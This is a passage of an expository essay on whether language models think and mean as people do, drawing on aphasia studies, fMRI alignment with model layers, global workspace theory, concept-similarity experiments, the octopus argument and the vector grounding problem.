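Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, collect many cases of people with severe damage to both vocabulary and grammar who can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems, reason about causes or work out what someone else believes. Brain scans of healthy people provide similar evidence. A network of areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds to language whether people hear, read or produce it, but does not respond to arithmetic. A different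 network, the multiple demand network, responds to mathematics, logic and other difficult tasks.

The language network also responds during some tasks that don't use sentences. Ivanova and colleagues analysed scans of 21 healthy people and found that the network responded when these people judged the drawings, although less than when they judged sentences. Healthy people may describe a drawing to themselves even if they don't need to. The two men with aphasia are better evidence of whether the task requires the language network, since they did it with most of that network damaged.

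Some evidence also suggests that language matters for harder reasoning. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) reports that people with more severe aphasia tend to do worse on complex tests such as Raven's Matrices, in which they complete a visual pattern. This may be because language helps people solve such problems, or because larger injuries damage both language and reasoning. Both explanations are compatible with the cases in which reasoning survived. Those cases involve adults who learned language before their injury, so they don't show whether people need language to develop the ability to reason.

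In 2024, Mahowald and colleagues made a matching argument about language models. They distinguished formal competence, knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, the ability to use language in the world, which draws on reasoning and knowledge. Models had become very good at formal competence but remained uneven at functional competence. They suggested that human-like language use might require separate mechanisms for the two.

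Models have since become much better at reasoning, even without written steps, as Greenblatt's two-hop tests showed. In the J-space experiments, removing the leading J-lens vectors nearly eliminated two-hop reasoning but barely affected judgements of grammar, which is also some evidence that models use separate mechanisms for the two.

The model's reasoning failed while much of its ability with language survived, which is only half of the human pattern. The other half appears in aphasia, where people lose language but can still reason. To test for this in a model, researchers would have to disrupt its grammar and vocabulary and check whether it could still reason. It might be unable to state its answer, but they could look for the answer in its activations or ask for a number. The separation would also differ physically, because the human language network is a set of brain areas, while the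 J-space consists of directions in activations that the model also uses for other things.

### Why middle layers best predict brain activity

A more direct comparison uses a model's activations to predict a person's brain activity. Participants listen to a story in a scanner while a language model processes the same words. Researchers then fit a linear map from one layer's activations h to the response at each small region of the brain:

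predicted response = W · h + c

Researchers test W and c on new stories and score each layer by the correlation between predicted and actual responses. Middle layers usually give the best predictions. If brains and models resemble each other because both predict the next word, we might expect the last layer to give the best predictions instead.

Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, propose that a model first builds an abstract description of the text and then turns it into a prediction. If so, brain activity should most closely match the model's representations at the end of the first phase. They tested this with brain scans of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcasts.

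As a measure of how rich a layer's description is, they used its intrinsic dimension. This is the number of independent ways in which the activations vary. A thread winding through a room takes up three-dimensional space, but a single number, the distance along the thread, identifies any point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. The estimate comes from distances between neighbouring points. If points are spread evenly in d dimensions, and rₖ is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, then roughly

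r₂ₖ / rₖ ≈ 2^(1/d)

In one dimension, finding twice as many neighbours means looking twice as far. In ten dimensions, it means looking only about 7% further.

In OPT-1.3b, a small model from 2022, the match with the brain peaked at layer 17. The error in predicting the next word, measured at each layer with the tuned lens, began to fall sharply at the same layer. In Pythia, the error fell more gradually. As the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia was trained, its intrinsic dimension and its match with the brain both came to peak at layer 13, so the peak is not simply a result of the architecture.

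Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, extended the work to six language models, three speech models and electrode recordings from nine people. In the language models, the layer that best matched the brain was 40–70% of the way through the network, while the last layer was always best at predicting the next word. A statistical model of the scanner data included both intrinsic dimension and prediction error. Layers whose intrinsic dimension was one standard deviation higher matched the brain 0.63 standard deviations better, while prediction error had almost no effect. In the electrode data, prediction error did have an effect, but it was only about a quarter as large as that of intrinsic dimension.

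A higher-dimensional layer might predict brain activity better only because it gives the linear map more dimensions to use. To check, Cheng and colleagues assigned random vectors to the words and transformed them to produce features of increasing dimension. As the dimension rose, the correlation with brain activity levelled off at about 0.04. The best layers of the trained models had lower dimensions but correlations above 0.1, so the correlation depends on what the features represent as well as on their dimension. Information about meaning was also easiest to extract with probes near the peak in dimension.

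They then trained one layer of a speech model, WavLM, to predict brain scans. The layer's intrinsic dimension rose, and probes could recover more information about meaning from it. This was the study's only intervention, and it changed a speech model, so it provides little evidence about how language models produce text.

These findings count against the idea that a layer resembles the brain because it is good at predicting the next word. Prediction still matters, though, because training on it produced the abstract features. Cheng and Antonello caution that similarity alone is weak evidence about mechanisms in the brain. The participants were listening, so the match concerns how people understand language, whereas Levelt's stages describe how they produce it. Repeating the study with people who are speaking would better test whether models and people get from knowledge to words in similar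 ways.

### The global workspace

Global workspace theory offers a way to compare language models with people by how they use information. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain has many specialised processes, such as recognising a face or keeping one's balance, that work automatically and largely separately. A workspace selects a small amount of information and makes it available to all of them, so the person can talk about it, remember it for a while and use it in a new task.

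Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and others developed the theory into an account of the brain, in which neurons with long connections spread the selected information. A stimulus can be just strong enough that people notice it only some of the time. When they notice it, their brain activity suddenly increases about 250 milliseconds after the stimulus and spreads widely, which the theory calls ignition. When they don't, the activity stays local and fades.

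In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on the J-space, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) find three main similarities. The model can report what is in the J-space. The J-space is also selective, since routine information such as line length stays out of it until a task requires it. Finally, its contents are broadcast, meaning that many later computations can use the same state. For example, one swap from France to China changed the capital, the language and the continent.

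The evidence for broadcast is more informative than the similarity in report, which follows largely from how the J-lens is defined.

Dehaene and Naccache also suggested new experiments, including one based on conditioning. When two stimuli overlap in time, people and other animals can learn that one predicts the other without being aware of the connection. According to the theory, learning across a gap of a second or two requires the workspace, because something has to keep the first stimulus active. In the version for Claude, a sequence that begins with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space made the model worse at completing the sequence across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent.

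The table compares the two systems where they differ or where the evidence is incomplete.

| Property | Human workspace, according to the theory | J-space |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | All or nothing, with competition for access | Abrupt switches between two concepts; competition only partly tested |
| Capacity | A narrow bottleneck; three or four items in working memory | About six ideas, with one or two at any layer |
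| Keeping information active | Loops between brain areas | One pass through the layers, then another for each new token |
| Physical basis | Partly specialised neurons | Directions shared by ordinary neurons |
| Lasting memory of events | Yes | Parameters do not change during a conversation |

The difference in capacity between people and models is smaller than it first appeared, because many of the roughly 25 active vectors in a typical readout belong to the same idea. The model also did worse at arithmetic while holding a concept in mind, though only moderately, as we would expect if both tasks share a limited capacity.

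The lack of loops is a more fundamental difference. A brain remains active without any input, whereas a transformer computes only when it has text to process. Dehaene and Naccache note that transformers partly make up for the missing loops, because successive layers can carry out successive steps, as they do in mental arithmetic, and each token the model writes becomes input for the next forward pass. A person can also remember a conversation the next day, but a conversation leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

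Dehaene and Naccache's commentary is not an independent test, because they are assessing their own theory and discussed the work with Anthropic while it was in progress. Butlin and colleagues warned that some of the J-space's contents may belong to separate mechanisms that the lens groups together. The comparison concerns what a system can do with information. Whether any experience accompanies it is a separate, disputed question.

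The model also lacks a body that occupies a place and produces signals of pleasure and pain. This could affect the content of its concepts as well as how it uses them.

### How similar the concepts are

A model might follow a human-like route from concept to word and still have a very different concept of a lemon. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a reverse dictionary to compare the concepts themselves. The model reads a few descriptions with the matching words, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", and has to supply "moon". They treat the vector it forms from the description as its representation of the concept. Using descriptions avoids the ambiguity of words such as "bat", which can stand for two concepts.

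Llama 3 70B gave exactly the expected word 80% of the time after one example and 89% after 24. To test whether the model was only matching descriptions to words, the researchers included the same description it was then asked about among the examples, but paired it with a wrong label, such as a random string. When this was the only example, the model copied the label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, the model increasingly gave the right word instead.

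Xu and colleagues tested whether the concepts stayed the same in different contexts. If the model represents a lemon as closer to an orange than to a hammer, that should remain true whichever examples come first. They calculated the similarity of every pair of concepts in each context and correlated the results between contexts. The similarities after one example had a correlation of 0.80 with those after 120 examples, and by 24 examples the correlation had risen to 0.97. The relations between concepts were therefore very stable once the model had enough examples to infer the task.

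The relations also resembled human ones. The similarity between the model's vectors for two words correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. In another test, people saw pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. The model's vectors predicted their choice 52% of the time. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, and the limit is about 68% because people don't always agree with each other. The vectors could also be used to rank animals by speed or size. Across 52 such combinations of category and property, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82.

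The team then used the vectors to predict brain activity in people looking at pictures of the objects. The predictions worked in much of the visual system, including areas that respond to particular categories such as faces and places. Vectors built from people's similarity judgements explained more of the activity in early visual areas, which process simpler features, than the model's vectors did. The model's judgements differed most from people's on colour, followed by texture and shape. Text may contain too little of this information, or convey it inefficiently. Xu and colleagues point out that people blind from birth also differ markedly from sighted people in what they know about colour.

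The vector is taken just before the model writes the word, so it may represent the chosen word as well as the concept. The poorer results for FastText suggest that the vector contains more than a fixed word meaning, but nobody changed the vectors to see which part mattered. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that models may not use these representations when they generate ordinary text.

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) give a reason to take that possibility seriously in *The Grounding Gap*. They asked 21 models to list whatever came to mind for abstract nouns such as "justice", repeating two experiments psychologists had run on people. For "art", a person might say "painting", "awe" and "creativity". In the first experiment, another language model sorted the answers into sensory and motor properties, emotions and internal states, social properties, and verbal associations.

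Models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer answers about emotions and internal states. Chlapanis and colleagues then checked, for each category of answer, whether the nouns that drew many such answers from people also drew many from models. They also repeated an experiment in which people rated how strongly they associated nouns with 14 properties, including colour, emotion and time. The table gives the average correlations.

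| Task | Best model with people | People with people |
|---|---|---|
| Listing properties of 293 abstract nouns | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Listing properties of 235 abstract words, with other categories | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Rating 751 nouns | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Larger models gave more human-like ratings but not more human-like lists. So the models have much of the information and can use it when asked directly, but when they answer freely, they don't draw on it as people do. For most of the properties, two Gemma 3 models had sparse autoencoder features that tracked human ratings, and strengthening such features produced more answers of the matching kind.

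The figures for people compare the averages of two groups, while each model's score averages ten runs. Ten runs of one model may be more like one person answering ten times than like ten different people, which would make the gap look larger. This can't fully explain the gap, because models from different companies resembled one another much more than they resembled people. The sorting was not the main cause either, since the result hardly changed when human labels replaced the language model's for three models. Additional training after the prediction stage may be partly responsible, because models without it were moderately closer to people. However, those models needed worked examples to do the task, which may have influenced their answers.

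Models match people less well on sensory properties, even when they only have to give ratings. The two Gemma 3 models' ratings of these properties were much further from human ratings than their ratings of most other kinds of property. Chlapanis and colleagues cite earlier studies that also found weaker agreement on sensory and motor properties. The errors on colour and texture in the reverse dictionary experiment fit this pattern. Human and model concepts are therefore most similar for categories and general relations, and less similar for how things look and feel.

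### Function, structure and correlation

The best evidence that models and people function similarly comes from the J-space, where changing a concept changes both the model's reports and its reasoning. Intermediate concepts in the model serve some of the functions that the workspace serves in people. There is no comparable evidence that a model goes through Levelt's stages, and a separate stage for word forms is unlikely because the model chooses a token in a single step.

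The reverse dictionary results show that the model's concepts relate to one another in ways similar to people's. People and models that infer a hidden rule also represent its context in a similar geometry. Both findings are about structure, and the property lists suggest that two systems can share such a structure but use it differently.

Activations from a model's middle layers can predict brain scans, but this correlation could reflect a shared way of processing language, or only the fact that both systems extract meaning from the same words. Researchers could remove particular concepts from the activations and see which brain areas become harder to predict. That would identify the information behind the match, but not show that the brain and the model compute it in the same way.

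## Whether training on text can give a model meanings

Suppose a model has a state for France that is the same in several languages and determines which capital the model names. Someone could accept this and still deny that the state means France. In a network that has only received text, the state might only be related to other symbols, and people interpret it as a country because they already know the country.

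### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the best-known argument for this view. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains every pair (e, i) in which someone can use expression e to evoke intent i. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. When someone says "Open the window!", that intent concerns a window in a room that the speaker and listener share. The argument then runs as follows:

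1. Meaning relates linguistic form to something outside language.
2. Training on text supplies only form.
3. A system can't learn a relation from examples of only one side of it.
4. A system trained only on text therefore can't learn meaning.

The amount of text makes no difference, because more text is only more form.

They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it repeats something B often said, "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear attacks A, who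 asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, and the octopus has no useful answer.

The story supports two separate claims. The first is that the octopus lacks meanings, since it could not pick out a coconut from a set of objects and its replies make sense only because A interprets them. The second is that the behaviour of a system without meanings will eventually reveal that it lacks them. When Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2 with the bear emergency, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

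The prediction about behaviour has not held up. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that newer models often give plausible answers to questions about coconut catapults. They therefore consider a stronger version of the story, in which A never notices the switch, so no conversation could show what the octopus lacks. But the failed prediction also weakens the original argument, because Bender and Koller held that helping A requires an accurate mapping from words to things. Either good advice doesn't require that mapping, or models can learn more of it from text than they thought.

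### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. "Justice" is meaningful although there is no object to point at, and so is "perpetual motion machine", although no such machine can exist. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" depends little on the stamps people have seen. People would still recognise a stamp that was made of glass, larger than a house or only online, if someone had paid for it to get a letter delivered. On their account, a concept's content lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which philosophers call its conceptual role. For a stamp, those other concepts include payment, letters and delivery.

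Bender and Koller's definition of meaning covers the examples of justice and impossible machines, because it refers to communicative intents, which can concern bank accounts or a purely hypothetical world. It is harder for them to explain what gives an intent its content. If a speaker's thought is about justice because of how it relates to thoughts about fairness, law and punishment, then a network with the same relations has much of what gives the speaker's thought its content.

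On this view, meaning is also a matter of degree. People had a concept of water before they knew its chemical composition, and learning it enriched the concept. Similarly, the octopus has part of the concept of a coconut but doesn't know what one looks like. This fits the finding that models' concepts are least like people's on sensory properties. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, important for some words and not for others.

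One objection is that the same relations may hold among different sets of things. Suppose all we know about two of a model's states, a and b, is that a stands for the capital of the country b stands for. Then they could stand for Paris and France, or Tokyo and Japan. Adding that the country produces champagne helps only if something has already fixed what "champagne" stands for.

A larger web of facts does not remove the problem if the pattern of relations is all that counts. Let R be the set of pairs that a relation holds between, and let π be any reshuffling of the things in the world. Then define a new relation:

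R′ = {(π(x), π(y)) : (x, y) in R}

Suppose we reinterpret a model's states so that its state for Paris stands for Tokyo, its state for Tokyo stands for Paris, and the rest stay the same. If we also reinterpret its relations to match, so that "is the capital of" becomes a relation that holds between Tokyo and France, everything the model represents as true is still true. The new relations are bizarre, but nothing in the pattern of the model's states rules them out, so something outside that pattern has to. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the related point that models learn patterns in human language about the world, not patterns in the world itself.

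A model may need very little outside help to connect words to the world. Piantadosi and Hill cite an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who gave GPT-3 a few colour words with their RGB codes (three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue). GPT-3 then produced good codes for other colour words. If a model already represents how colours relate to one another, a few known codes determine the rest. But the codes are also text, and GPT-3 may have recalled many of them from training. Recall explains another of Patel and Pavlick's tests less well. In that test, the model learned direction words for a small grid drawn in text characters and could still apply them when the researchers rotated the grid.

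### How much of the world is in text

Text supplies only form in the sense that a text file contains only characters, but those characters can carry information about whatever produced them. Astronomers can build a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity causes those movements. Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can likewise reveal human concepts because people used those concepts to write it. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a 2021 study in which probes recovered the coordinates of cities from language models better than chance, with greater accuracy in larger models. Models each trained on a different language also arrange their states in similar ways.

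Bender and Koller could accept these findings. They agree that the octopus learns a reflection of what A and B mean, and that neural networks capture similarities in meaning, but they consider this a weak reflection. Researchers can measure how weak it is, for example by comparing models trained on text with models trained on images.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this hypothesis, text and images are like those shadows, and larger networks come closer to modeling the reality that produces them.

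To test it, the team took pictures and their captions from Wikipedia, gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and checked whether both kinds of model grouped the same items together:

score = average over items i of |N_text(i) ∩ N_image(i)| / k

N_text(i) contains the k captions whose vectors are most similar to that of caption i, and N_image(i) contains the k pictures whose vectors are most similar to that of picture i. For example, if k is 3 and a captioned picture of a dog has items 12, 40 and 77 as its nearest neighbors by caption and items 12, 77 and 95 by picture, it scores 2/3 because two of the three neighbors are the same.

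With 1,024 pairs and k set to 10, unrelated models would score about 0.01. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

They also gave a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Some networks learn by distinguishing things that occur together from things that don't. Under ideal conditions, the vectors f(a) and f(b) that such a network learns for two events satisfy

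f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability that the events occur together and c is a constant. If red and orange each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 4%, the ratio is 0.04/0.01 = 4, so they occur together four times as often as chance would predict. A network trained on photographs and one trained on sentences would learn the same similarities if the ratios were the same in both. In a test with colours, both kinds of data did give roughly the layout that people perceive.

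The proof requires every event to correspond to exactly one picture and one description, so that neither loses information. Real text doesn't meet this condition. Bender and Koller note that the distribution of words may not match the distribution of things. Their example is that nearly every dog has four legs, but people seldom say so.

### What the critiques found

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks have more dimensions in which chance correlations can appear. Deeper ones offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report only the best pair. To correct for this, the team repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which picture and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.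 The trend towards convergence then largely disappeared from measures that compare the whole arrangement of items. The networks still agreed on which items are neighbours, though not on how far apart they are.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned what the surviving agreement means. Among 1,024 items, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. Among millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. As the team enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the agreement score between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This was still far above chance, but pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 in similarly enlarged collections. When the neighbourhood grew with the collection, to 1% of all items, agreement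 between text and images stayed stable. The models therefore share broad categories but organise the details differently.

More detailed captions helped only up to about 100–250 words. When Koepke and colleagues ranked recent language models by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the original upward trend did not continue, although it partly continued on tests closer to predicting text. They kept the vision models fixed, so improving the vision and language models together might give a different result.

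Other critics dispute the interpretation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations are aligned but objects that the distribution of events in the world isn't a representation, so representations can't converge on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures can't solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a state usually responds to dogs but sometimes to foxes at dusk, it could represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or represent "dogs or foxes at dusk" and always be right. Comparing two networks that share this state would not show which description is correct.

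These results bear on another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, in which a system is trained on English text and a large collection of photographs, then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They consider the test plainly unfair because nothing in the training data links the words to the pictures. But if text and images had exactly the same structure, with no symmetries, a system could learn how they relate from each separately, without any labelled examples, much as someone could match two unlabelled maps of the same coast. Koepke and colleagues cite a 2025 study that matched images with text in this way, but only on collections with 100 categories. The shared structure may be enough to link "dog" with pictures of dogs, but probably not to link a sentence with the particular scene it describes.

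### Training on images and outcomes

Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained only to predict text. They allow that a system could learn some aspects of meaning from captioned photographs, or from conversations with a record of whether people understood each other. Developers also train many current models on images, people's ratings of answers and whether a task succeeded, so the argument doesn't apply to those models as it stands.

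Bender and Koller imagine a model that learns from all the Java code on GitHub, without ever seeing what any program does, and then has to execute one. Developers can supply the missing connection between code and its effects by running the programs a model writes and rewarding it when the programs pass their tests. Bender and Koller's argument still applies to models trained only to predict text, including many of those in which researchers found concepts shared between languages.

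Adding images doesn't settle the matter, though. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a device that records everything a person sees, hears, feels and does, and a network trained to predict the next moment in these recordings. The network's states for words would be richly linked to sights and movements, but it would still only receive recordings. Anyone who thinks that text leaves a model cut off from the world therefore needs to explain why recordings don't. On their view, whether a network's states have meaning depends on why it has those states, and neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient.

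### What would make a vector about something

The vector grounding problem is the question of how a network's vectors could refer to things in the world without people interpreting them. It updates a problem that Stevan Harnad posed in 1990 for programs that manipulate symbols. In his example, someone who knows no Chinese and has only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese can look up word after word without ever learning what any of them refers to.

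Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers call "grounding", including links to the senses, to other words and to a database. They argue that only referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents, solves the problem, since a link from a word to an image raises the same question about the image. They take two conditions for it from philosophical theories of representation:

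- The state carries information about the thing, possibly through a long causal chain.
- Evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carried that information.

The selection condition gives the state a function, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts survived by doing so. It also explains how a state can be wrong, which is a common test for representation. A state that training selected for tracking dogs is wrong when it responds to a fox. Selection history can therefore solve the disjunction problem, which correlation can't.

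A model's state for France can meet the information condition through the people who wrote about France. Similarly, most people can talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near it, because others have. The selection condition is harder to meet, because training on text prediction rewards a state for leading to the word that appears in the text, whether or not the text is true.

Coelho Mollo and Millière offer two arguments that models can meet it. The one they consider more straightforward is about training after the prediction stage, when developers reward factually accurate answers. States that help a model to be accurate then persist because of what they track in the world. A weakness of this argument is that if human raters share a false belief, they will reward a state that tracks their opinion more than one that tracks the truth, and the state's function may then be to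 represent opinions. Rewards that depend on whether a program runs, or whether a robot picks up a cup, are less open to this objection.

They argue more tentatively that predicting text can be enough in some domains, because tracking a situation can be more efficient than memorising the many ways to describe it. Their main example is Othello-GPT, whose internal representation of the board persisted because it helped to predict legal moves. They expect this to happen only in limited domains, because ordinary text doesn't follow rules as strict as Othello's.

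Not everyone accepts this solution. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but maintains that the problem is still unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that referential grounding is evidence of understanding, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what it achieves if it isn't. A reader of their later Brains Blog post objects that engineers also tune simple controllers to guide successful behaviour, so the account may imply that very simple devices have meanings. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, since they claim only reference, but having meanings would then be a much smaller achievement than most people assume.

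Another answer is that models inherit the ability to refer to things from the people who wrote their training text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Mandelkern and Linzen argue that people can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because their community has used his name for generations, and that models trained on that community's texts may refer to him in much the same way.

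### What experiments can decide

The same survey reports that in 2022 about half of researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. More experiments will resolve only part of this disagreement, because the accounts of meaning differ on what a state needs in order to have meaning.

| Account | What a state needs in order to mean France | What experiments on the network can show |
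|---|---|---|
| Communicative intent | A link to what people use the word to talk about | Whether pictures of France, or a user's aims, activate the state |
| Conceptual role | The right relations to other states | Most of what matters, such as whether replacing the state changes the capital, language and continent |
| Inherited reference | A place in a chain of use that leads back to France | Very little, because the answer lies in the model's history |
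| Selected function | A history in which training kept the state because it tracked France | What the state tracks, and when in training it became useful |

Experiments can test some of the disputed assumptions behind these accounts. For example, researchers could train a model with raters who share a known false belief, then check whether the states behind its answers match the facts or the raters' belief. They could also save copies of a model during training to see whether a state for France appears when that state begins to improve the model's predictions.

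But two people could agree on every such result and still disagree about whether the state means France, if one thinks relations are enough for meaning and the other requires contact with the country. Bender and Koller could accept that a model forms a state for France before it writes "Paris" and uses that state to choose the word, but they would deny that the state is a meaning.
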